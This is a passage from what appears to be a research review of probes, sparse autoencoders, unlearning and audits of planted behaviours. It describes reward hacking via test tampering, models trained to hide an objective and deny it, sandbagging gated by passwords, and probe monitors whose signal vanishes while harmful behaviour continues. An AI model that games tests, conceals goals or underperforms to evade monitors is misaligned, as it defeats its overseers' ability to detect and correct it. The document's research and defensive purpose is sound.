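According to *Beyond SAEs* (2026), it is still unclear when a dictionary recovers the features a model really uses. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, which reviewed 138 studies up to October 2026. When a search for a feature fails, the cause may be the form of the concept, the number of features allowed to fire, the training text or the encoder, and they recommend testing the suspected cause while holding the others fixed. To show how much one setting can matter, they cite a synthetic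 experiment with 128 known features, in which a TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them with 20 active features per input but only 23.4% with 50.

If labelled runs from checkpoint B are available, the most direct test is to fit the same kind of linear probe separately on the raw activations, all the feature strengths, and the reconstruction error.

| Raw activations | Feature strengths | Error | Likely explanation |
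|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Fails | The property is in the dictionary, perhaps in other features |
| Works | Fails | Works | The property is beyond the dictionary's reach |
| Works | Works | Works | The dictionary captures part of it |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | No linear signal at this layer, or too few examples |

The third row is common, and the raw-activation probe can show how the signal divides. Because *x* is the sum of the reconstruction and the error, the probe's score on *x* is the sum of its scores on those two parts. If the average scores of tampering and honest runs differ by 4, and the reconstruction accounts for 1 of that, the other 3 come from the error, which holds the content that the dictionary left out. The same calculation at checkpoint A is a necessary baseline because some autoencoders underestimate feature strengths. A feature that should have a strength of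 3 might have 2.5, and the missing 0.5 is then in the error even though the dictionary contains the concept.

The raw-activation probe is also the right baseline for judging the dictionary as a monitor. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with it whenever the target is known, and giving both methods the same labels. They describe a study in which probes that combined dictionary features over many tokens seemed to beat probes on raw activations, but the advantage shrank when the raw-activation probes could combine tokens too. If a feature is silent while the raw probe still works, the dictionary has failed, and the silence is not evidence that the model has lost the property.

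Researchers can test, without retraining, whether a named feature is missing only because of the encoder. The encoder picks features in one pass, with weights fitted to checkpoint A. The test discards the encoder, keeps the decoder directions, and searches for the sparse set of feature strengths that best reconstructs each activation. If the named feature comes back, the dictionary had the right direction and the encoder failed to select it.

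Otherwise, the company can retrain the dictionary on checkpoint B with text in which tampering matters. Muhamed and colleagues give a recipe. They start from a small seed set, use a search model to retrieve similar passages from a large corpus, and fine-tune a general dictionary on what comes back. For physics, 9,200 tokens of seed text brought in 13.9 million tokens. They also tried replacing the average loss with a tilted one:

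(1/*t*) log( average of exp(*t* · loss) )

Four examples with losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5 have an average loss of 2. Their tilted loss is about 3.7 at *t* = 1 and approaches 5 as *t* grows, so training concentrates on the examples the dictionary reconstructs worst, which may be the rare ones.

In the running example, the seed set would be recorded tampering runs from checkpoint A, since the patched model produces almost none. Training the dictionary on activations from both checkpoints keeps the features comparable. Du and colleagues did this, as did Wilhelm and colleagues with their ordinary and hacking copies.

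*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) trained a new dictionary at every checkpoint it studied and matched features whose activation strengths on the same samples had a correlation of at least 0.5. Dictionaries trained with different seeds can divide the space differently, so a feature can seem to disappear only because the dictionary was retrained. Training two dictionaries with different seeds on the same checkpoint shows how often that happens.

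Gerasimov and colleagues' per-feature probability makes the check more exact. Suppose the model has not changed between checkpoints. If a tampering feature recurs in 90% of dictionaries trained on checkpoint A, one dictionary trained on checkpoint B would miss it 10% of the time, and two would both miss it about 1% of the time. If it recurs in only 30%, five dictionaries would all miss it about 17% of the time. The calculation assumes that the dictionaries are independent, and they should all have the size and training text used at checkpoint A, since a change in either can make a feature appear or disappear.

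Training both checkpoints' dictionaries from the same seed avoids some false losses of features but can create false survivals. Borobia and colleagues matched 50 to 80% of features between intact and lightly pruned models, compared with about 3% between dictionaries trained from different seeds, apparently because the dictionaries for the intact and pruned models started from the same weights. In Gemma 3 with 30% of its weights pruned by magnitude, 76% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 15% of the most frequent fifth. They suggest that pruning spares specialised features. Rare features may instead survive because they receive few updates and so stay close to the same random starting direction in both dictionaries. Their survival would then be weak evidence about the model. Checking whether matched features fire on the same inputs would help distinguish these explanations.

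## Experiments that try to remove a property

In the comparisons of frozen probes and dictionaries, the later training mostly had some other purpose, so when a signal faded, it was unclear what had happened to the property. Researchers can test this more directly by training a model to lose a property they know it has. Afterwards they can check the model's behaviour, test both the old probe and a new one, and measure how easily the property returns.

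### Training against a probe

A company with a tampering probe could use it as a training signal, rewarding the model for activations that the probe scores as honest. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports an experiment of this kind on harmful answers. The researchers started with two chat models that complied with harmful requests. One was Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no built-in moderation, and the other was a copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct that had lost its tendency to refuse. They fitted a probe at one layer on 750 harmful and 750 benign answers. At each of 50 training steps, the model answered 16 new prompts, half of them harmful, and training adjusted it to lower this loss:

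loss = average over answer tokens of max(0, 1 + *z*) + β · KL

Here *z* is the probe's score for a token, and a positive score means harmful. A token with a score of 2 adds 3 to the sum, a token with −0.5 adds 0.5, and a token at −1 or below adds nothing. The KL term measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary instructions have moved from the original model's. It discourages changes that damage other abilities, and the constant β sets its weight.

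When the researchers kept the probe frozen, the probe loss fell to zero, but the models still gave harmful answers. On StrongREJECT, a rating of harmful compliance from 0 to 1, the average score stayed above 0.40 for every model and type of probe.

This is partly because the loss covers benign answers as well as harmful ones, so lowering every score together is enough to reduce it. If harmful and benign tokens scored like the tampering and honest runs in the theory section, a fall of 3 in every score would cut the average loss on a harmful token from about 3 to 0.4 without bringing the two groups closer together. The activations did move in roughly this way. This is the clearest case in this field of a signal vanishing while the behaviour continued.

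The researchers then updated the probe after every step, continuing to train it on the same labelled answers with the current model's activations. Each update moved the boundary back between the two groups, so shifting both groups together lowered the loss only briefly. Harmfulness fell sharply, and the probe's weights rotated by as much as 90° from their starting direction.

Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses at the checkpoints the researchers selected. One model, asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" with chicken, and many other answers were garbled, especially those from Mistral. The researchers also trained Qwen3-14B against probes for dishonesty, and its answers stayed coherent. On MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs, its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with linear probes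 and to 0.75 with groups of linear probes.

The harmlessness also persisted after one attempt to reverse it. Removing the direction that controls refusal raised the ordinary Llama model's harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the scores of the models trained against updated probes by only −0.03 to +0.07. The behaviour of those models evidently did not depend on that direction.

Finally, the researchers fitted new linear probes on the trained models. The table gives the highest AUC at any layer for models trained against a single linear probe.

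| Probe during training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training (original model) | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Frozen | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Updated after each step | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Refitted from scratch after each step | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The researchers conclude that harmfulness remains detectable after this kind of training, which is useful for monitoring the text a model produces. But the new probes perform equally well on models that still comply with harmful requests and on models that have mostly stopped, because the researchers fitted and tested them on a fixed set of answers that the trained models had not written. Such a probe measures whether a model can recognise harmful text, which a harmless model can also do. Like Duan's refitted probes, it therefore provides little evidence about the model's own inclinations.

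### Toxicity in a small model

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) instead fitted probes on Gemma-3-1B's own responses to toxic online comments. They labelled the responses with a separate toxicity classifier and used the average activation over each response as the probes' input. They then trained the model in two ways.

The first was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response over another. For each prompt, the original model generated five responses, and either the text classifier or the probes picked the least and most toxic. The second was supervised fine-tuning on toxic comments, with the probe's toxicity score added to the loss as a penalty. In the table below, held-out probes are frozen probes that played no part in the training.

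| Training | Toxic responses | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier chooses | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe chooses | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes choose | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, probe penalty | 35% | 0.943–0.947 | 0.957–0.973 |

The original model gave toxic responses to 22 or 23% of prompts. Refitting restored detection in the fine-tuned models. The AUC of the probes used for the penalty fell only slightly, from 0.974 without the penalty to between 0.942 and 0.958 with it.

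Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO with probes preserved the signal because the model had to keep representing whatever the probes used to choose between responses. A simpler explanation is that these probes only selected texts before training began, so no gradient passed through them and training did not directly push activations away from them. The DPO results are therefore weaker evidence about the effects of training against a probe than the fine-tuning results are.

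The refitted figure of 0.770 probably reflects a shortage of positive examples rather than partial removal of the model's representation of toxicity. The older, held-out probes reached 0.866 on the same model, and a well-fitted new probe should do at least as well. Wehner and Fritz used 500 responses to fit each original probe. If they did so again, a toxicity rate of 11% would have given them only about 55 toxic responses. They also ran each condition once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so 11% and 14% differ by three responses.

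Some of the 90° rotation in the harmfulness experiment may come from refitting the probe rather than from a change in the model. When Wehner and Fritz fitted probes on different samples from the same unchanged model, the probes had low cosine similarity, because many weightings can separate the same two groups. Fitting two probes on one checkpoint and measuring the angle between them would show how much of the rotation comes from refitting.

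### The same text through two checkpoints

A probe's average score can fall after training because the model writes different text or because it represents the same text differently. Running one set of responses through both checkpoints separates the two causes. Let *s*ₐ and *s*ᵦ be the frozen probe's average score on the activations of checkpoints A and B, and let *t*ₐ and *t*ᵦ be the responses that each checkpoint wrote. Then

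*s*ᵦ(*t*ᵦ) − *s*ₐ(*t*ₐ) = [*s*ᵦ(*t*ᵦ) − *s*ₐ(*t*ᵦ)] + [*s*ₐ(*t*ᵦ) − *s*ₐ(*t*ₐ)]

The first bracket compares two models on identical text, so it measures the change in representation. The second compares two sets of text on one model. Suppose the average score falls from 0.8 at checkpoint A to 0.1 at checkpoint B. If B's responses also score 0.1 when run through A, the whole fall comes from the text. If they score 0.7, then 0.6 of the fall comes from the representation.

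Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, used the first bracket to measure drift in Qwen3-4B. They trained the model by reinforcement learning on programming problems with an exploitable test setup, and penalised responses that a probe flagged. They had fitted the probe on three earlier runs without a penalty. When they repeated those runs with the same random seeds, which mainly set the order of the training problems, the drift was 0.0 (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.01). With seven new seeds it was −0.32 (−0.36 to −0.27), so the probe's score for identical text fell by about a third of its 0-to-1 scale.

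Reward hacking was suppressed in both groups, so behaviour alone would not have revealed the difference between them. A company that applied the frozen probe to the final models would have got lower readings for the new seeds, partly because the representation had changed. Probes that Wong and colleagues fitted on data from outside the coding environment drifted by a similar amount, −0.24, with a wider interval of −0.37 to −0.12.

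The measure cannot distinguish a representation that has moved from one that has been removed. A drift of −0.32 could come from a shift that affects all text, a rotation, or the loss of whatever the probe detected. It could also come from a change in disposition, since a model that no longer tends to cheat may process a cheating response differently. Scoring harmless text in the same way would detect a general shift, and refitting the probe would show whether the two classes are still separable.

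### The retrained model as a reference

Researchers who study unlearning, whose targets can be chosen data or a chosen ability, have a more exact standard for removal than those who train against probes. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, state it as follows. Let *D* be the training data, *D*_f the part to forget and *D*_r the rest, and let *A* be the training procedure. An unlearning method *U* should give a model that behaves like one trained on *D*_r alone:

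*U*(*A*(*D*), *D*_f) ≈ *A*(*D*_r)

The retrained model *A*(*D*_r) contains nothing learned from *D*_f, because it was never trained on *D*_f. It also shows how much of the forgotten material a model can infer from the remaining data, which is usually at least some. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports results for image classifiers that had to forget one class. A linear probe fitted on the original network identified 98.2% of the forgotten class, and a probe fitted the same way on a network retrained without that class still identified 45.1%. Four unlearning methods reduced the network's own accuracy on the class to between 0 and 0.02%, but probes on those networks identified 70 to 83%.

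Without the retrained network as a baseline, one would measure the remaining signal from zero, and even perfect removal would look like failure. Relative to the retrained network's 45.1%, the four methods left about 47 to 72% of the gap between the retrained and original networks.

Retraining a large language model from scratch costs too much, so most unlearning studies don't do it. In the tampering example, the company could make a less expensive reference by starting from the weights it had before reinforcement learning and training a copy with the test file read-only throughout. That copy may still tamper occasionally when given the chance, as Wu and Tang's models trained without write access did on about 2% of problems. A patched model that tampered at the same rate as the copy under the same conditions would match the reference on behaviour, even if that rate was above zero.

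### Silent outputs and quick recovery

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, compared what unlearned language models say with what a decoder can extract from their hidden layers. They begin with a theorem that applies to any model with a final linear layer. If that layer ignores some direction in the activations, then information stored along it cannot affect the output. The information in the activations has a lower bound that does not depend on the final layer at all:

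*I*(*S*; *R*) ≥ ½ log(1 + *N*/τ²)

*S* is the sensitive content, *R* is the activation, *N* measures how widely the signal for *S* varies, and τ² is the variance of the noise along the same direction. If *N* is three times τ², *R* carries at least one bit about *S*, even if the output reveals nothing about it. Samanta and colleagues' toy network, in which only the decoder changed, is an example. The theorem proves that this outcome is possible, but experiments are needed to show whether real unlearning methods produce it.

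For each layer, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a decoder, a copy of the model's output layer, to answer questions directly from that layer's activations. They trained the decoders on 80% of the questions about the forgotten material and tested them on the rest. When asked for a year mentioned in a forgotten news article, models from three unlearning methods answered 2004, 2001 and 2000. The decoders at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005, for all three models.

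RMU, a method that pushes activations on forgotten material in a random direction, had seemed successful on hazardous biology questions. Multiple-choice accuracy after RMU was 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%, and linear probes had found little in earlier work. A decoder that wrote free answers also recovered substantially more than the probes had. A method can lower multiple-choice accuracy just by making the model rank a few answer letters wrongly, which is much easier than making the content unreadable.

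However, a trained decoder can supply information that it learned in its own training. One of the data sets has 400 questions about 20 fictitious authors. Unless the researchers kept all the questions about each author on one side of the train-test split, the decoder could learn about an author from some questions and use that information to answer others. The experiment lacks a comparison with the same decoder on a model that was never trained on these authors.

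Reisizadeh and colleagues also tested relearning. They fine-tuned each unlearned model for 75 steps on a small part of the forgotten news articles and measured how closely it could then reproduce articles from the forget set.

| Model | Verbatim recall after unlearning | After 75 steps of relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no unlearning | 56.3 | – |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 |
| GradDiff | 22.5 | 73.2 |
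| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 |

PARS, the paper's own method, resembles training against an updated probe. It repeatedly fits decoders on several layers and trains the model to make them fail. After relearning, its recall is about a third lower than that of SAM, a method designed specifically to resist relearning.

Two of the models ended well above the original's 56.3, so they must have learned something from the 75 steps. A model retrained without the articles would also have improved after those steps, but the size of that improvement can't be determined from these figures. The jump from 0.3 to 41.5 is therefore not enough to show that hidden memories returned.

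Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) demonstrate the problem in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which was released before the data set of fictitious authors, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about some of those authors, and its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly. The model had never seen the facts it was tested on, so it cannot have been recovering suppressed knowledge. The questions evidently share patterns that help with guessing.

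Prompts can also inject information. Other researchers had raised an unlearned model's accuracy to almost 55% on a set of fewer than 1,300 four-option questions by placing an optimised string of 100 tokens before each one. Feng and colleagues estimate that recording that many correct answers would take about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55, or 1,430 bits. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, each token can carry about 15 bits, so the string could hold about 1,500 bits. To test this, they optimised a string on a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct that they had overfitted to the test questions. Adding that string before the questions raised the accuracy of the ordinary model, which had never undergone unlearning, from 39.9% to 53.8%.

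### Recovery that cannot come from the test

By the same information argument, a test is better when the intervention is too small or too unrelated to contain the missing answers. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which a model's accuracy on the biology questions fell from 64.4% to 29.9% after RMU. Fine-tuning on five examples of material that RMU was meant to leave alone raised it to 62.4%. Five unrelated examples cannot have supplied some 400 additional correct answers, so the model must have kept nearly all of the knowledge.

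*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) tries to recover unlearned knowledge without fine-tuning. The researchers made a second forget set from authors outside the original one and measured how unlearning it changed the average activation at each layer. They then added these differences, as steering vectors, to the activations of the model that had unlearned the original set. This recovered over half of the lost performance on the English forget set and some of it on the sets in other languages. Because the vectors came only from other authors, they held no facts about the forgotten ones. They seem to have reversed a general effect of unlearning that had blocked access to those facts.

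Xu and colleagues' experiments provide similar evidence. They had Yi-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, unlearn 100 batches of research abstracts and code in succession, then briefly fine-tuned it on the same material.

| Learning rate | Stage | Accuracy on forgotten data | Accuracy on retained data |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Original | 78.9% | 65.5% |
| 0.000005 | Unlearned | 9.1% | 6.2% |
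| 0.000005 | Relearned | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | Unlearned | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.00003 | Relearned | 2.1% | 1.8% |

At the lower learning rate, the recovery to 80.0% on the forgotten data is open to Feng and colleagues' objection, since the model had just trained on that data. But the model did not train on the retained data during relearning, and its accuracy on that data still recovered from 6.2% to 65.0%. The unlearning had evidently disabled the model's general ability to use what it knew. Optimised prompts, five worked examples and low-precision weights all failed to bring the knowledge back, so a company relying on those tests would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

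Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used models small enough to retrain, so they could build a proper reference. They trained a model of 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and trained the reference, an "oracle" of the same design, on the English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's output probabilities on both languages until the difference was close to zero. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to match the same outputs.

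All three models then trained on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle, while the model that started from random weights learned at about the oracle's speed. The same thing happened when the ability to remove was multiplication and division. Since both imitators produced nearly the same outputs as the oracle, the difference in speed must come from what remained in the bilingual model's weights. Matching the oracle's outputs, even on the forgotten data, therefore did not remove the ability.

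Lee and colleagues turned this into a method that applies ordinary unlearning, then trains a fresh network to imitate the unlearned model. The copy resists relearning far better than the model it imitates. A version that needs less computation mixes noise into the unlearned model's weights, then repairs the damage by training the noisy model to imitate the unlearned one. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resists relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80% of the computation that retraining needs.

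### Slow loss after fast suppression

Removal can also follow suppression in a single training run. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar in which each symbol can expand in several equivalent ways. They then fine-tuned the models on sequences that used only half of those expansions, without penalizing the others. The models soon stopped producing the omitted expansions. But for a long time afterwards, when an omitted expansion appeared in the input, the models gave it nearly the same activation as its permitted equivalents and predicted the next symbol correctly from it. This ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

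Luo and colleagues attribute the slow decline to random movement of the weights. The optimiser they used changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step. If successive changes agree in direction, a weight moves ηt in *t* steps. If their signs are random, it typically moves η√*t*. With η = 0.0001, 100 consistent steps move a weight by 0.01, while random steps take 10,000 to cover the same distance. If this explanation is right, dividing the learning rate by three should make suppression take three times as long and the decay of the representation nine times as long. Measurements at three learning rates fit both predictions. Luo and colleagues also changed the loss function so that it stopped penalising the deleted expansions once the model rarely produced them. The representation decayed on the same schedule, so continued suppression was not the cause.

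They repeated the experiment with a transformer trained on English and French and then on English alone. It stopped writing French long before 100 steps of English-only training. When they brought French back before about step 100, the model recovered it immediately, but after that it recovered far less, and a coherent French context hardly improved its predictions compared with an uninformative one. English and Turkish gave similar results. Two larger code models also stopped showing a behavior before it became hard to recover, though only in limited cases.

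For the company, this means that a reading can vanish for different reasons at different times. A few hundred steps of patch training might leave a tampering representation intact, while months of later training on other tasks could erode it unintentionally. The 100-step figure comes from one eight-layer model and does not carry over to others. Settings unrelated to the patch also affect the erosion. Weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, can make it happen sooner, and a penalty on moving away from the original weights can prevent it.

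After Xu and colleagues' run at the higher learning rate, relearning restored accuracy to only 2.1%, but the run also destroyed the knowledge the model was meant to keep. Before any relearning, they measured how far each layer's average activation had moved in the plane of the original activations' two main directions. Averaged over layers, the distance was 11.5 at the lower learning rate, where the knowledge came back, and 133 at the higher one. The 95% interval for the larger figure is 60 to 206, so the measure separates extremes but may not settle cases in between.

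They came closest to targeted removal with a method that changes only influential weights. Accuracy fell from 78.9 to 37.8% on forgotten data and from 65.5 to 55.9% on retained data, and relearning raised accuracy on the forgotten data to only 46.9%. They call the removal only "seemingly" irreversible, because they relearned on retained data alone in this test, whereas a tenth of the forgotten data was enough to restore performance in their main experiments.

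### Matching the retrained model's features

If the retrained model is the standard for removal, one can also ask whether an unlearned model resembles it internally. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, first explain why that would matter when the outputs already agree. In their example, each network multiplies its features by a final layer of weights. For two images, the retrained network has features (1, 0) and (0, 1) and final weights (1, 1), while the unlearned network has features (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) and final weights (1, ⅓). Both networks output 1 for both images, although their features for the second image differ.

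A training step on the first image adds that image's features to the final weights. The retrained network's weights become (2, 1) and its outputs 2 and 1. The unlearned network's weights become (2, ⅓) and its outputs 2 and 1.8. The step changed the second image's output only in the unlearned network, because that network represents the two images as similar. Dolgova and colleagues prove more generally that the two networks' outputs still match after every possible single step of this kind only if all the inner products between feature vectors are the same in both networks.

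They then tested eight unlearning methods on small image classifiers that had to forget a fifth of their training data, one class from each of 20 groups. Because networks retrained from different random seeds learn different features, the researchers compared sets of 20 networks rather than single ones. Most methods did well on the standard measures, but none closely recovered the retrained networks' features on the forgotten images. Some left the features close to those of the original networks, and others moved them far away without bringing them closer to those of the retrained networks.

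Dolgova and colleagues froze each network's features and trained a new final layer on the retained data plus half of the forgotten data. The further a network's features were from the retrained network's, the more its accuracy on the forgotten data differed from the retrained network's after the same treatment. Among the methods that had moved away from the original network, some had higher accuracy than the retrained network and some had lower, so some had lost more than retraining would remove. On an unrelated task, recognising flowers, the retrained network reached 90.3% and the worst method 75.5%.

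The researchers also edited the features directly. When they restored features that the retrained network had and removed ones it lacked, later behaviour moved closer to the retrained network's. Adding random features instead did not close the gap on new tasks.

*Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion, that unlearning can succeed without making a network's layers more similar to those of the retrained network. It found that an unlearned network was not necessarily more similar, layer by layer, to the retrained network than the original was. The two papers disagree partly because they define success differently. If a network will never train again, its present outputs may be all that matters. A checkpoint in the middle of training will change further, so Dolgova and colleagues' standard fits it better.

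Removing training data can lead a retrained network to learn a new feature. In a small mathematical model, the full data supports an easy shortcut, and a more complex feature cancels out because a minority of examples contradicts it. Deleting that minority, however small, makes the complex feature useful, so a network retrained on the remaining data learns it. This retrained network, which serves as the reference, then has a feature the original never had. A difference between an unlearned model and its reference may therefore be a feature the unlearned model lacks, rather than a remnant of the deleted data.

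### Moved, removed or undecided

The strongest evidence that a property was moved or suppressed is that the behaviour continues, or returns after an intervention too small to have taught it. Evidence that the property was removed is strongest when the model relearns it no faster than a model that never had it. Several of the experiments provide neither kind of evidence.

| Result | Verdict | Reason |
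|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe used in training | Moved | Harmful answers continued, and a new probe worked |
| Biology questions after RMU | Suppressed | Five unrelated examples restored the answers |
| Forgotten authors, several languages | Largely suppressed | Vectors from other authors restored over half |
| Korean, after copying the oracle's outputs | Suppressed | Faster relearning than the oracle |
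| French, after long training on English | Largely lost | Slow recovery, and French context no longer helped |
| Yi-6B at the high learning rate | Destroyed | Relearning failed, but on retained data too |
| Updated probes, harmful answers | Undecided | New probes test recognition of harmful text |
| Toxicity after DPO with a classifier | Undecided | Probably too few toxic responses for refitting |
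| Verbatim recall of news articles | Undecided | No retrained model went through the same relearning |
| Drift of −0.32 on identical text | Undecided | The measure excludes a change of text and nothing else |

In the clearest cases, researchers removed facts or languages by rebuilding the network, training it for a long time or damaging it severely. Dingeto's finding that facts stopped being readable may be an exception, but it was tested only with linear probes. A disposition such as tampering could be harder or easier to remove. It might depend on a few late adjustments to abilities that the model keeps, in which case a small change in the weights could eliminate it and a similarly small change could bring it back. Researchers could train both the patched model and the reference copy, which was trained with read-only tests, for a few hundred steps in the old, exploitable environment. If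 both began tampering equally quickly, there would be little reason to think that the patch had left anything behind.

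## Planted dispositions and audits of production models

If the company's probe doesn't fire on checkpoint B, the company can't tell whether the tendency to tamper is gone or the probe has missed it. Researchers can create a case where they know the answer by planting a tendency themselves. One group, the red team, trains a model to behave in some unwanted way and usually also to deny it. A second group, the blue team, gets the model with no information about the planted tendency and reports what it finds.

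If the red team plants tendencies in 20 models and the blue team detects them in 12, the blue team's methods have a sensitivity of 60% on these models. Flagging every model would give a sensitivity of 100%, so a complete study also includes clean models and counts false alarms. Researchers call models with planted tendencies "model organisms", after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study in place of humans.

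### A hidden objective

In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a red team taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, have 52 flaws, all of them invented. One was that reward models give high marks to any recipe containing chocolate. The red team then trained Claude to exploit 47 of the flaws. Claude also exploited the other five, so the red team concluded that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. They also trained it never to admit this aim.

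Of the four blue teams that investigated, the three with access to a sample of the training data found the objective and the list of flaws, while the team without the data failed. The fastest success took one researcher 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and browsed the active features until finding one that fired on training documents about reward-model flaws.

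Anthropic found the same documents by running an ordinary semantic search of the training data with the same sentence, which weakened the evidence that the autoencoder was reading out something the model was hiding. The autoencoder did better when the researchers started from the model's odd behaviour, such as adding chocolate to an omelette recipe. Searching the data with that recipe returned more recipes, but features about reward-model flaws were active while the model wrote it. The researchers switched these features on and off and showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

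This audit had one planted model and no clean ones, so it can't be used to estimate sensitivity or a false-alarm rate. It was also easier in one respect than auditing a patched coding model would be, because the planted objective came from training documents that describe it in words. A model that learns to tamper through reinforcement learning has no such documents in its training data.

Later work did find the objective without the data. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built a tool of the kind Dingeto studied, which describes activations in words. They rewarded descriptions from which a second model could accurately rebuild the activation. Auditing agents that could read these descriptions identified the root cause of the planted model's behaviour more often than agents without them,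 and sometimes did so with no access to its training data. The descriptions usually get the theme right but sometimes invent details, such as a particular king in a text about a dynasty. They also leave out 20 to 40% of the variance in the activations, so a concept can be present in the model but missing from the description.

### Sandbagging models and decoys

The UK AI Security Institute included clean models in the audit described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). The red team prepared two models that sandbagged, meaning they concealed their ability during a test, and performed fully only when a password or trigger appeared in the prompt. It also prepared three harmless models, two of which had odd habits meant to attract suspicion. The blue team's main tool for examining model internals was a deception probe, fitted on activations recorded while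 a model followed instructions to play an honest or a dishonest character.

| Model | What the red team did | Deception probe |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Trained it to imitate a weaker model on most tasks | Scores clearly raised on many tasks |
| Oak | Trained it to underperform on one hacking task and to overuse double negatives | False alarms from the double negatives, and no useful signal for sandbagging |
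| Baobab | Harmless, but overuses double negatives | False alarms |
| Maple | Harmless, but switches languages | Raised scores, because of a poor comparison set |
| Yew | Harmless, a small model padded to look larger | No consistent rise |

After 160 person-hours, the blue team had classified one of the five models correctly. They accused all three harmless models and cleared Cedar, mostly because they relied on transcripts and prompting. Taylor and colleagues judge that the probes would have led to somewhat better predictions, but the blue team did not trust the probes enough to act on them. In a second, 80-hour phase, the team could also train the models. Training Cedar on a single worked example of a task raised its accuracy so much that they correctly changed their verdict. They still got two of the five right, because they ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking task. According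 to an analysis after the game, the training would have raised Oak's accuracy by about 35 percentage points.

Oak is the most relevant case for interpreting an absent signal. The probe's scores on Oak were no higher when the model was sandbagging than when the researchers supplied the trigger that unlocked its full ability. The blue team could not run this comparison because they did not know the trigger. Instead, they told each model to underperform and checked whether the probe's score rose as accuracy fell. On Oak it did not, so they disregarded the probe. Without this check, they might have taken a low score as evidence that Oak was not sandbagging.

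Maple's false alarm came from calibration. The blue team measured each model's scores against a small set of ordinary conversations, and Maple's scores on the tests were high by comparison. When the researchers later used a larger and more varied set, the difference disappeared.

After the game, the researchers tried more specific tools. They trained probes on examples of a small trusted model sandbagging when instructed to. These probes also missed Oak, and they missed Cedar on one of the tasks where it sandbagged. The researchers also applied a public dictionary, trained on the original Llama 3.3 70B, to the two sandbagging models. One feature was labeled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information". Fine-tuning had lowered this feature in Cedar by about one unit on ordinary chats, so it was stronger during tests than in the original model only after the researchers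 corrected for that shift. The unmodified Llama model could have caused a false alarm, since its strongest feature during the tests was about refusing unethical requests.

### Larger suites, and what they leave out

Taylor and colleagues could not estimate a detection rate from two sandbagging models and one blue team. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, to allow many repeats of each audit. The researchers built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B by planting each of 14 hidden behaviours in four ways. They trained each model on either example conversations or synthetic documents describing the behaviour, then used one of two kinds of training against confession. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

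Tools that read or modify activations raised the audit success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, which were planted with documents and given the weaker training against confession. On models planted with conversations and given the same training against confession, the tools made almost no difference (34.4% against 33.5%). On models given the stronger training against confession, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The best tools were prompting methods that did not use the model's internals.

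Sheshadri and colleagues also show that an audit can fail even when a tool provides a relevant signal. In one of the 14 behaviours, which is close to the running example, the model hard-codes answers to tests it can't pass honestly. The dictionary features on this model included one for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for hard-coding. The features did help with another model, which was biased against AI regulation, and the agent found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1.

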